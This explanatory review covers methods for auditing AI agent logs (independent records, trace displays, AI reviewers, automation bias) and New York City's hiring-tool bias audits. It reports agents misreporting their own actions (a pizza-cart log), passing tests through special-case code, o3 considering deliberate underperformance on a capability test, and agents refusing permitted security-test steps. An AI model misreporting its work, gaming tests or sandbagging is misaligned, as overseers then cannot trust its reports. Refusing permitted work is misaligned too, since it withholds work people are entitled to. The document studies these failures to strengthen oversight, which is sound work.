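Researchers noticed the dropped tool calls in one SWE-agent run because the independent record had four messages and the harness's record had only the last two. For the invented test report, the independent record ended with the model's real reply.

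| Test of the comparison | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False records written by aider | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Primary runs, with the originals at hand | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Second-driver runs, one unseen record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
| Third-vendor runs, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Cline and opencode with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

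A harness legitimately writes some text that never passes between it and the model, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. With the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it flagged 37 clean records from the second-driver runs. Most of these ended with a tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. The researchers then extended the exemptions, which reduced the false alarms to 1. They did so partly in response to these records, so the lower figure is not a fair measure of how the method would do on new ones.

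The third-vendor test is much stronger because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs existed. Rules that were too loose could also produce zero false alarms by never flagging anything. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of 199 clean records from the two tests with the independent record of a different run, and the software flagged every one. The comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean third-vendor records, but SWE-agent had actually dropped those tool calls.

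The researchers also tested the comparison against a model that knew its rules, and found a weakness that they then repaired.

The method delayed each model call by only about a millisecond. The independent record and one copy of the harness's record together need 1.08 times the storage of the original, although the researchers' system used 2.78 times because it kept many intermediate copies.

### What the independent record cannot show

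A log of messages shows that somebody sent them, but not that they were true. In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change failing test results to passing ones before sending them to the model or recording them. The false results appeared in both records. The log of processes revealed the changes because it included each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit codes identified all 11 runs in which the harness changed a result, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

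In two of the runs with a modified harness, the fault was still there at the end. Claude reported this correctly when it had only the harness's record, but when it also had the independent record, it wrongly reported that the agent had fixed the fault in both runs. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a reader could mistake a second copy of a false statement for confirmation.

Other gaps come from where the independent record sits. If a tool output never goes back to the model, the record has only the exit code, not the text, so the comparison missed one rewritten entry in the third-vendor runs. The comparison also does not check the prompts that the harness writes.

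The method also assumes that whoever operates the independent record is honest. The model provider's own copies of the model calls offer some protection, and in the third-vendor runs they matched the independent record exactly for all 708 calls. But when the researchers later added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so a reviewer should not count on getting them.

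Other designs would put the independent record elsewhere. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes outside witnesses that also record messages between agents and changes to an agent's memory. Each witness numbers its entries so that a missing one leaves a visible gap, but this works only on the channels the witnesses cover. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls sign a receipt and publish it encrypted. In the email example, the mail service could then confirm a delivery without relying on the firm. Receipts would help less with the coding agent's edit to a local file, because no outside service is involved.

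### Does a second writer matter more than a better reader?

Dai and colleagues conclude that "What makes a record evidence is a second writer, not a better reader." The evidence for this is strong for missing entries, since their readers could not recognise a missing reply even when asked directly, while the comparison found nearly all omissions. But the experiments do not establish that a second writer is more useful than a better reader in general.

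The test compared readers who had one record with software that had two. The researchers also gave the model readers both records, but only to name the fault and cite evidence for it. On the primary runs, this changed their accuracy by two points or less. The researchers did not ask the model readers to look for alterations using both records, so it is unclear whether the software succeeded because of the second record or because it compared every item.

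The software also depends on skilled people. Its false alarms fell from 37 to 1 only after people worked out which entries were harmless. A firm with a different harness would need someone who can do the same, and who can distinguish between a file the harness shortened on purpose and a tool call it lost.

Such checks are easy to get wrong. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines software that turned the records of 30 runs into text for model reviewers. The software dropped every tool call, which left 53 of 60 steps blank, yet the hashes still matched. The reviewers' answers did not reveal what was missing. Claude Opus 5 often declined to judge a blank step, while GPT-5.6 Terra marked 13 of 27 blank steps as errors even though the agent's action had been correct. Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of the 30 incorrect steps before the researchers restored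 the calls and 20 afterward.

In that case the full record existed, and only the reviewers' copy was incomplete. Comparing the copy with the source would have fixed the problem, but adding a second writer would not have. Xia and colleagues also found that two separately written checking programs both checked that every tool call had a result, but neither checked that every result had a call. The researchers studied only one pipeline, which they chose because they already knew it had a fault, so their findings can't show how common such mistakes are.

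Better reading can help a reviewer find faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step of the run, the model caught every fault of the four kinds on which it had previously been guessing, and flagged none of 100 sound runs. Those faults were visible in an accurate record of a simple simulated task, so the result does not apply to falsified records.

Digital forensics comes closer, because its practitioners examine computer traces that somebody may have forged. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018), students planted false browser activity on a disk image, and no other student mistook a forgery for an original. *Tampering with digital evidence is hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) ran a similar experiment with forged network connections in copies of a computer's memory, and also tested forensic professionals at a conference.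 *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed these studies and added new ones in which the forgers removed traces.

| What the forger did | Readers | Forgeries detected | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added traces to memory | Students | 8 of 10 | 0 of 12 |
| Added traces to memory | Professional teams | 75 of 91 | 8 of 92 |
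| Removed traces from a disk | Students, first attempt | 20 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
| Removed traces from a disk | Students, after a clearer task description | 19 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Removed traces from a disk | Professional teams | 34 of 54 | 17 of 47 |

The professionals caught 82% of the added traces with a 9% false alarm rate, far better than the volunteers in *Hearsay* did with invented entries. They were much worse at removed traces, detecting 63% with a 36% false alarm rate. That is a 27-point advantage over chance, about the same as the volunteers' overall. The professionals did not clearly outperform students, though the comparison is unfair to them because they worked under time pressure.

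These results suggest that skilled readers have some ability to detect a forged record. But in a disk image, the browser, the file system and the operating system each leave their own traces, and a forger has to make all of them agree. One of the two best professional teams tried to recreate the image to have something to compare the evidence with. Readers of a harness's record have far fewer traces to compare, so the skills that work on a disk may be much less effective.

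Trained experts can also disagree. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports an experiment by Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror with 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries. Background information about the case influenced what the examiners observed, and their findings were often inconsistent with each other. According to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*, they all had the same three-gigabyte evidence file and four to five hours to work on it.

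A reader often needs an independent record to find omissions. Detecting false entries also depends on whether the reader knows what to check them against.

### What a trial with trained auditors would add

The human panel's results are weak evidence of how professionals would do. The researchers recruited volunteers they knew at their own institution and thanked them with a drink. Those who looked for alterations judged about 35 copies each. None of the volunteers could ask for another record or question the developer, though doing so is a large part of what auditors learn.

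The models that read the altered records were not the best available either. The researchers used Claude Fable 5 in one check of their source code audit, but not to read these records. Because no run lasted more than seven minutes, the study does not show whether a reviewer could find one false entry among thousands of steps. A longer record has more places to hide a change, but it may also contain more entries that conflict with the change.

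A better trial could test both trained auditors and untrained readers, with and without an independent record. If training raised detection without raising false alarms when readers had only the harness's record, the researchers' conclusion would be too strong. If auditors improved only when they also had the independent record, the conclusion would be well supported. Either result would be more useful than the present comparison between people with one record and software with two.

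Zhao suggests that researchers plant known violations in runs for which they hold complete records, then delete fields, whole entries or the independent record, and re-sign the shortened log. They would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of a breach, and time each check. The sample should also include ordinary software faults, like SWE-agent's, that nobody chose for being hard to see.

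If a professional spent half an hour on each record, repeating the panel's 690 verdicts in such a trial would take 345 hours. Schneider and colleagues concluded from their forensic experiments that few people have the necessary skills, so researchers should design a study that works with a small number of participants. They also warn that participants may interpret the same task differently and that results from this kind of experiment are very noisy.

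The scoring would need particular care. If an auditor received a record with a missing reply, answered "undecidable" and asked for the model provider's copy, the detection rate in *Hearsay* would count that answer as a miss, even though it was the right response to the evidence.

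## Do fuller records, better displays or AI reviewers improve accuracy?

About nine in ten of the unaltered records in *Hearsay* were faithful enough not to mislead a reader, but a reviewer can still reach the wrong finding from an accurate record. A firm that wants fewer wrong findings could keep more detail, present the same detail more clearly, or have a model do some of the reading. Researchers tested all three in 2026, and the results depended heavily on what the reviewer had to find.

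### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface displays the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

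In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work. They could step in and correct it, so the results below are for the person and the agent together.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

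In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was to estimate the child's price when it could not find it. This happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

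Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked only the final answer. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The one failure in the pizza task had a different cause. The participant had ordered garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two. A longer log of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent had misreported its own action. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the cart.

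### Three ways to shorten the trace

In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and kept the full trace available beside them. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links from its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each completed requirement.

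| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Yet an agent can follow a sensible plan and carry out one step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the execution. The specification directs attention to whether the answer meets each requirement. But some participants felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other two displays.

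Each display had its own three tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants ranked the full trace last for preference but first for how well they thought it would support checking. On both measures, they ranked the specification highest of the other three, followed by the citation display and then the flowchart. Overall accuracy with these three displays followed the same order.

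### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, so that participants could click a requirement to see the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual results. The formula is g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271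 with the ordinary trace. The 41-second gap is about two thirds of the typical spread of 62 seconds, and g is −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means the new interface was faster.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
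| Confidence when an error was missed, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first two intervals include zero, so the new interface may have made no difference to speed or accuracy. The third only just excludes zero.

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that both extra correct verdicts were on right answers that participants no longer rejected. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so they found no more errors than before, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. That added confidence would be a problem for a firm that uses reviewers' confidence to decide which runs to review again.

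The ticks may have contributed. The researchers marked up the interface from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They also think the study may have understated the difference between the interfaces, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves. A busy reviewer would probably do that less often.

### A display that did improve accuracy

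*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a much better result for a visual display. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real coding runs. For half the questions they read the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, a coding tool, and for the other half they used a diagram that shows the agent's actions in sequence, with failed ones in red. Accuracy was 76% with the terminal output and 95% with the diagram, and the average time per question fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds.

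These results are compatible with the Magentic-UI studies because the participants had different tasks. People asked where an error lies know from the question that there is one, and in the multiple-choice format they also see the right answer among the options. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies first had to suspect that something was wrong.

A diagram can colour a step red only if the software detects that the step failed. In one example from *From Watching to Steering*, a user opened three red steps and worked out that the first had done no harm and that the other two had failed because the agent had no tool for writing files. Errors like these produce error messages, but an estimated ticket price and the special case in the refund code that made the test pass both look like successful steps. These displays may help more in a dispute, where someone already knows what went wrong, than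 in a routine check.

### What reading logs reveals

Kirgis and colleagues argue for reading logs systematically instead of relying on scores. Besides the cheating described earlier, they collect cases in which a score was too low or hid a risk. A scoring bug understated one model's results by 16%. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a capability test before it answered honestly, and only its reasoning text showed this.

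They propose four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, because this determines how much evidence it needs. Someone looking for rare database deletions can check every alarm by hand, so they should worry more about missed cases than false alarms.
2. Confirm that the log contains the parts that matter, including the full instructions. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule.
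3. Write a precise rule for each label, then compare the labels with human judgements, preferably on runs that nobody used to write the rule.
4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before saying that it affects the outcome, and avoid causal claims without a suitable experiment.

Their worked example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark with 50 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes bookings in a database. They examined the runs of 13 models, starting with tasks that almost every model failed and that more capable models failed relatively more often. Two models then judged whether the agent deserved to pass, using the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the official result. The researchers checked each task by hand afterwards.

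Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those percentages correspond to 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10 out of 25, so models almost never succeeded reliably on the faulty tasks. This is partly because the search started with tasks that models failed, which would make it harder to find faults that let a wrong answer pass. But another team had already found many of the same problems, as Kirgis and colleagues later learned, so it is less likely that Kirgis and colleagues were reading too much into the logs.

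A reviewer should therefore be careful with a run already marked as a failure, because the agent may have followed the policy correctly. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found a similar problem when they reread a web agent's failed runs. In each of four settings with 165 tasks, they found between 9 and 14 successes that the automatic check had missed, for example because a correct answer was in the wrong format. They reread only the failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores, and some of the runs that passed may have been failures.

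Gan and colleagues also ranked the evidence. The state of the website came first, followed by screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. The agent's own notes came last and could never override what the reviewers observed. In the pizza task, a reviewer who followed that order would have checked the cart before relying on the log.

### A procedure for thousands of logs

A firm with thousands of runs cannot practically read every log closely. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that combines close reading with scanners, which detect patterns automatically. A scanner can be a keyword search or a model with written instructions. The seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and analyse the results statistically.

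They illustrate the procedure with agents that scored unexpectedly low on a test of cybersecurity skills. They read some low-scoring runs and found that agents had declined key steps, often calling them too dangerous. They then searched all the logs for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. So they had a model sort the runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model read whole runs, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later.

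Scanners of this kind sometimes make odd mistakes, such as starting to do the task in the log instead of grading it, or reporting content that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues recommend that scanners quote the passages they rely on and give an explanation before a grade. They also advise people to check a sample of the runs a scanner did not flag, to find what it misses, and to validate the scanner again after any change of model. Ideally, the people checking should not see the scanner's answers first.

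Much of this applies only to large collections of runs. For someone reviewing a single run, the main benefit of a validated scanner is that its error rates are known, so the reviewer has some idea of how far to trust its flag.

### How accurately models locate faults

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether a model can find the fault in a trace. One is TRAIL, by Darshan Deshpande and colleagues. Annotators marked 841 errors in its 148 traces and sorted them into 21 categories. General assistant tasks account for 117 of the traces and software repairs for the other 31. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reported new results on TRAIL in October.

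| Method, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Assistant tasks: errors located | Assistant tasks: located and correctly categorised | Software repairs: errors located | Software repairs: located and correctly categorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's own judge, which reads the trace once | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

In Sauron, the method Sanayei and colleagues developed, one model requests short extracts from the trace and proposes claims about them. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and a final check accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. Sauron did clearly better than a single reading, but on software repairs it still failed to locate more than half of the errors. The percentages do not count passages that a method wrongly flagged.

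The second benchmark, Who&When, comes from the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. According to *DeFA* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The reviewer has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because the same agent may act many times in a run.

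| Result | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| FALAT, systems generated by an algorithm | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| FALAT, hand-crafted systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT, overall | 72.3% | 50.0% |

The first two rows are the best results in *FALAT* (June 2026), and the third is from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026). The best of these methods picked the wrong step half the time. In *Hearsay*, models named the fault in 74% to 91% of the primary runs. But those were short coding tasks, and the models had to describe the fault in the code and didn't have to find the step in the run that had caused a failure.

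*FALAT* typically came within a few steps of the right step, which is close enough to be useful to a person who will read the surrounding steps. It would not be close enough to determine automatically who was responsible, since the neighbouring step may belong to another agent.

The answer keys are not fully reliable either. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous and may require expert knowledge. In the newer Who&When Pro, some runs have several acceptable answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that in almost half the runs in one part of a benchmark, the harness, not an agent, produced the answer that counted. A method that learned to blame the web-browsing agent for a provider's server error could score well on such runs.

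### When more evidence helps an AI reviewer

Sanayei and colleagues also tested directly whether AI reviewers do better with a fuller record. They prepared 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent, planting a fault in only one run of each pair. Two existing reviewers, Autorubric and Gandalf, judged the runs with and without the trace.

| Reviewer | Evidence | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
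|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Final response | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Final response and full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final response and final state of the data | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | The same, with the full trace | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | Response, final state and trace | 97% | 2% |

Without the trace, Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, and Gandalf did little better than guessing. Both improved greatly with the trace. This is good evidence that a fuller record helps, but many of the planted faults were visible only in the trace, so having it was bound to improve the results.

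The trace did not help with every fault. When the agent's claims contradicted the final state of the data, Gandalf and Autorubric flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones, by 27 and 94 percentage points, even with the full trace. Both also did slightly worse than chance when an action had silently failed to change anything. These are versions of the pizza problem, since the trace contains a convincing account and the evidence against it is somewhere else. Sauron, which compares the trace with the final state, flagged the faulty versions more often, by 90 and 100 points on the two faults. Gandalf also had access to the final state, so having both kinds of evidence was not enough without comparing them.

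An AI reviewer does not need to read the whole record. When Sanayei and colleagues gave Sauron the complete trace instead of short extracts, its overall score rose by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost tripled. DuoTrace, the method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, selects which steps another method should review. This raised GPT-5's accuracy in identifying the exact step of a failure by 13.6 points. It therefore makes sense to keep a full record and have the reviewer read a well-chosen part.

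Sauron would probably score below 97% in other settings, because its developers also designed the planted faults used in that test. It scored much lower on TRAIL, where another team marked errors that agents had really made.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides some evidence that ordinary traces often contain enough to expose a mistake. In 72% of failed runs, something earlier in the trace contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases (about 63% of all failed runs) no agent acted on it. These agents were carrying out a task rather than reviewing it, but a careful reviewer could have found the same contradictions without more logging.

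### Automation bias and the difference between agreement and accuracy

Firms often have a model label the runs and a person check the labels. The main risk is automation bias, where the person accepts a wrong label or overlooks a fault because the model did not flag it. Confirming a label usually takes one click, while rejecting it requires finding evidence against it. Article 14 is meant to support awareness of this bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it, since a participant in the third Magentic-UI study admitted to being able to "shut [their] brain off when using these systems".

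High agreement between the person and the model does not show that either is right. Suppose a model labels 100 runs as compliant or not and gets 80 right. A reviewer who confirms every label agrees with the model on all 100 runs, and 20 labels are still wrong. A second reviewer, who doesn't see the labels, is also right 80% of the time but makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. This reviewer will agree with the model on about 68 runs, 64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong. The second review is more useful because the firm can reread the other 32 runs, which include about 16 of the model's 20 errors.

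In a study from October, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) had agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. Software labelled each run according to whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent had verified a result, and whether it had recovered from a bad one. One of the researchers then reviewed 90 runs with these labels visible and confirmed all of a run's labels in one step for 67 of them.

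The reviewer agreed with the software on the final answer in all 67 comparisons, but every comparison came from those one-step confirmations. Two people who had not seen the labels later reviewed 40 runs and also agreed with the software on every final answer. The labels were therefore probably right, but the first review was weak evidence of that.

The verification label did much worse. The reviewer and the software agreed on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewer thought the agent had verified something in only 6 runs and the software in 16, so they would agree on about 76% of runs by chance. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0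 is chance. Software that labelled every run "not verified" would have agreed with the reviewer on more runs, 75 of the 81.

The two people who worked without the labels agreed no more closely with each other. They gave the same answer on verification in 30 of 40 runs, again with a kappa of 0.29. Verification is hard to judge because agents often correct a result without saying so. For example, a calculator may return 29 when the answer is 30, and the agent carries on with 30. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that counts as verification, and nobody can say which label is accurate until they agree on a definition.

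*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) got a very different result in November with a stricter procedure. It studied how agents recover from their own mistakes and used a model to judge part of the outcome. Two of the researchers each read ten conversations in full, without seeing the model's labels or each other's answers. They answered six specific questions about each conversation, such as whether the user had explicitly agreed to a correction after the agent described it. Only the user's own words counted as agreement, and the researchers could answer "unsure". They had already calibrated the instructions on separate cases. Both researchers and the model gave the same answer to all 60 questions.

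Hiding the labels rules out the simplest kind of automation bias, and the questions resemble what auditors call suitable criteria, because each one specifies what would settle it. But the 60 answers come from only ten conversations. If the people and the model disagreed on at least one answer in a quarter of all such conversations, ten random ones would still contain no disagreement about 6% of the time. The two reviewers had also helped design the study, and outsiders might read the questions differently. When Sanayei and colleagues examined 65 disagreements between Sauron and human annotators, all but three were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed.

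Reviewers asked precise questions can also agree perfectly on something that matters little. For example, they might all confirm that the log contains an approval for every email, even though an employee approved the emails without reading them.

When a firm tests its reviewers on runs with known faults, it should hide the model's finding until the human reviewer has recorded their own. This would also help in ordinary reviews, but it uses up the time the model was supposed to save, so most firms could probably do it only for a sample of runs. That sample should include some runs the model passed and some it flagged.

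## Do checklists and mandatory audits find violations?

Dokme and colleagues' reviewers probably agreed on every answer because their questions were so precise. A checklist applies the same idea to a whole review, as the reviewer works through items that somebody chose in advance. This takes little effort and is consistent, but reviewers can miss a fault that matches no item, or one that matches an item nobody really checked.

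In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers, the city and the state have since examined how employers comply.

### What Local Law 144 lists and leaves out

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

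The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people from each group. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

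The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The table draws mainly on its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

| What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A bias audit within the past year | What the employer should do about a bad result |
| An independent auditor | The auditor's qualifications, since the department approves no auditors |
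| Data from real use of the tool, or test data if there is too little | How realistic the test data must be |
| Rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together | Age, disability and pregnancy; the auditor may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data |
| A public summary on the employer's website | A central register where anyone could look it up |
| Notice to candidates ten business days before use | Whether the candidate can have a person decide instead |

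If a tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off, so this measure can miss a large difference between groups. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, the selection rates are 8% and 2%. The ratio is then 0.25, but the law does not require the auditor to calculate it.

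### Why silence was not a violation

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The rate among ordinary employers may have been lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits.

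The law applies only if a tool meets its definition, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so this result doesn't establish that most of the others were breaking the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation and listed seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The second column below applies the law's requirements to each reason.

| Possible reason | Would it be a violation? |
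|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the definition |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Depends on whether it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
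| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Depends on whether the posting is "clear and conspicuous" |

In Zhao's terms, the claim that a silent employer had broken the law was undecidable because there was no evidence of which tools the employer used or how much weight it gave their output. An outsider cannot get that evidence from a website, but the city could ask for it. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

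Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law had therefore changed at least one employer's behavior without anyone finding a violation.

The audits that employers posted looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers may be posting mainly the favorable ones. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that relied on a published ratio could cost far more.

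Someone who checks only posted audits is in much the same position as a reviewer who has only the agent's own log, because in both cases the party under review chose what they can see.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

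| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports based on test data | 16% |
| Reports whose type of data the researchers could not identify | 9% |
| Audits that lacked the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the law compares each group with the group with the highest rate. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. A simple checklist or spreadsheet formula would catch both problems.

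The test data are harder to check with a checklist. One auditor used a random number generator to create applicants' scores. The hiring tool did not produce those scores, so they are useless for evaluating it. Yet if the checklist only requires the summary to explain where the data came from, a reviewer could tick that item as long as the summary described the method honestly. A reviewer has to understand the explanation to recognize that the audit is worthless.

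Missing information about applicants could also change the results. Suppose a_app people from a group applied and a_sel of them advanced, while x other applicants did not state their group. If all x belong to that group, its true selection rate lies between a_sel / (a_app + x) and (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x).

For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 0.3, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

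They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would fall to 28% of the ratios, which is still a large share.

The finding that 53% of audits had a low ratio differs from the nine out of 386 in *Null Compliance* partly because the latter figure counts individual ratios, not audits. One audit can contain up to 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and all their combinations, so it has many chances to include a low one. The study that found the 53% also covered a longer period and many more audits.

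An employer may also post an audit that contains little of its own data. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer new to the tool can rely on the pooled audit without contributing any data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. A job seeker could therefore read a lawful audit and learn almost nothing about how the employer that posted it treats applicants.

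Software can run many of the checks the law requires. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that automates the required tests. Their company sells the tool, but they still warn of limits in the law's data requirements, its metrics and the groups it covers.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DLA Piper reports that the state's auditors examined the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

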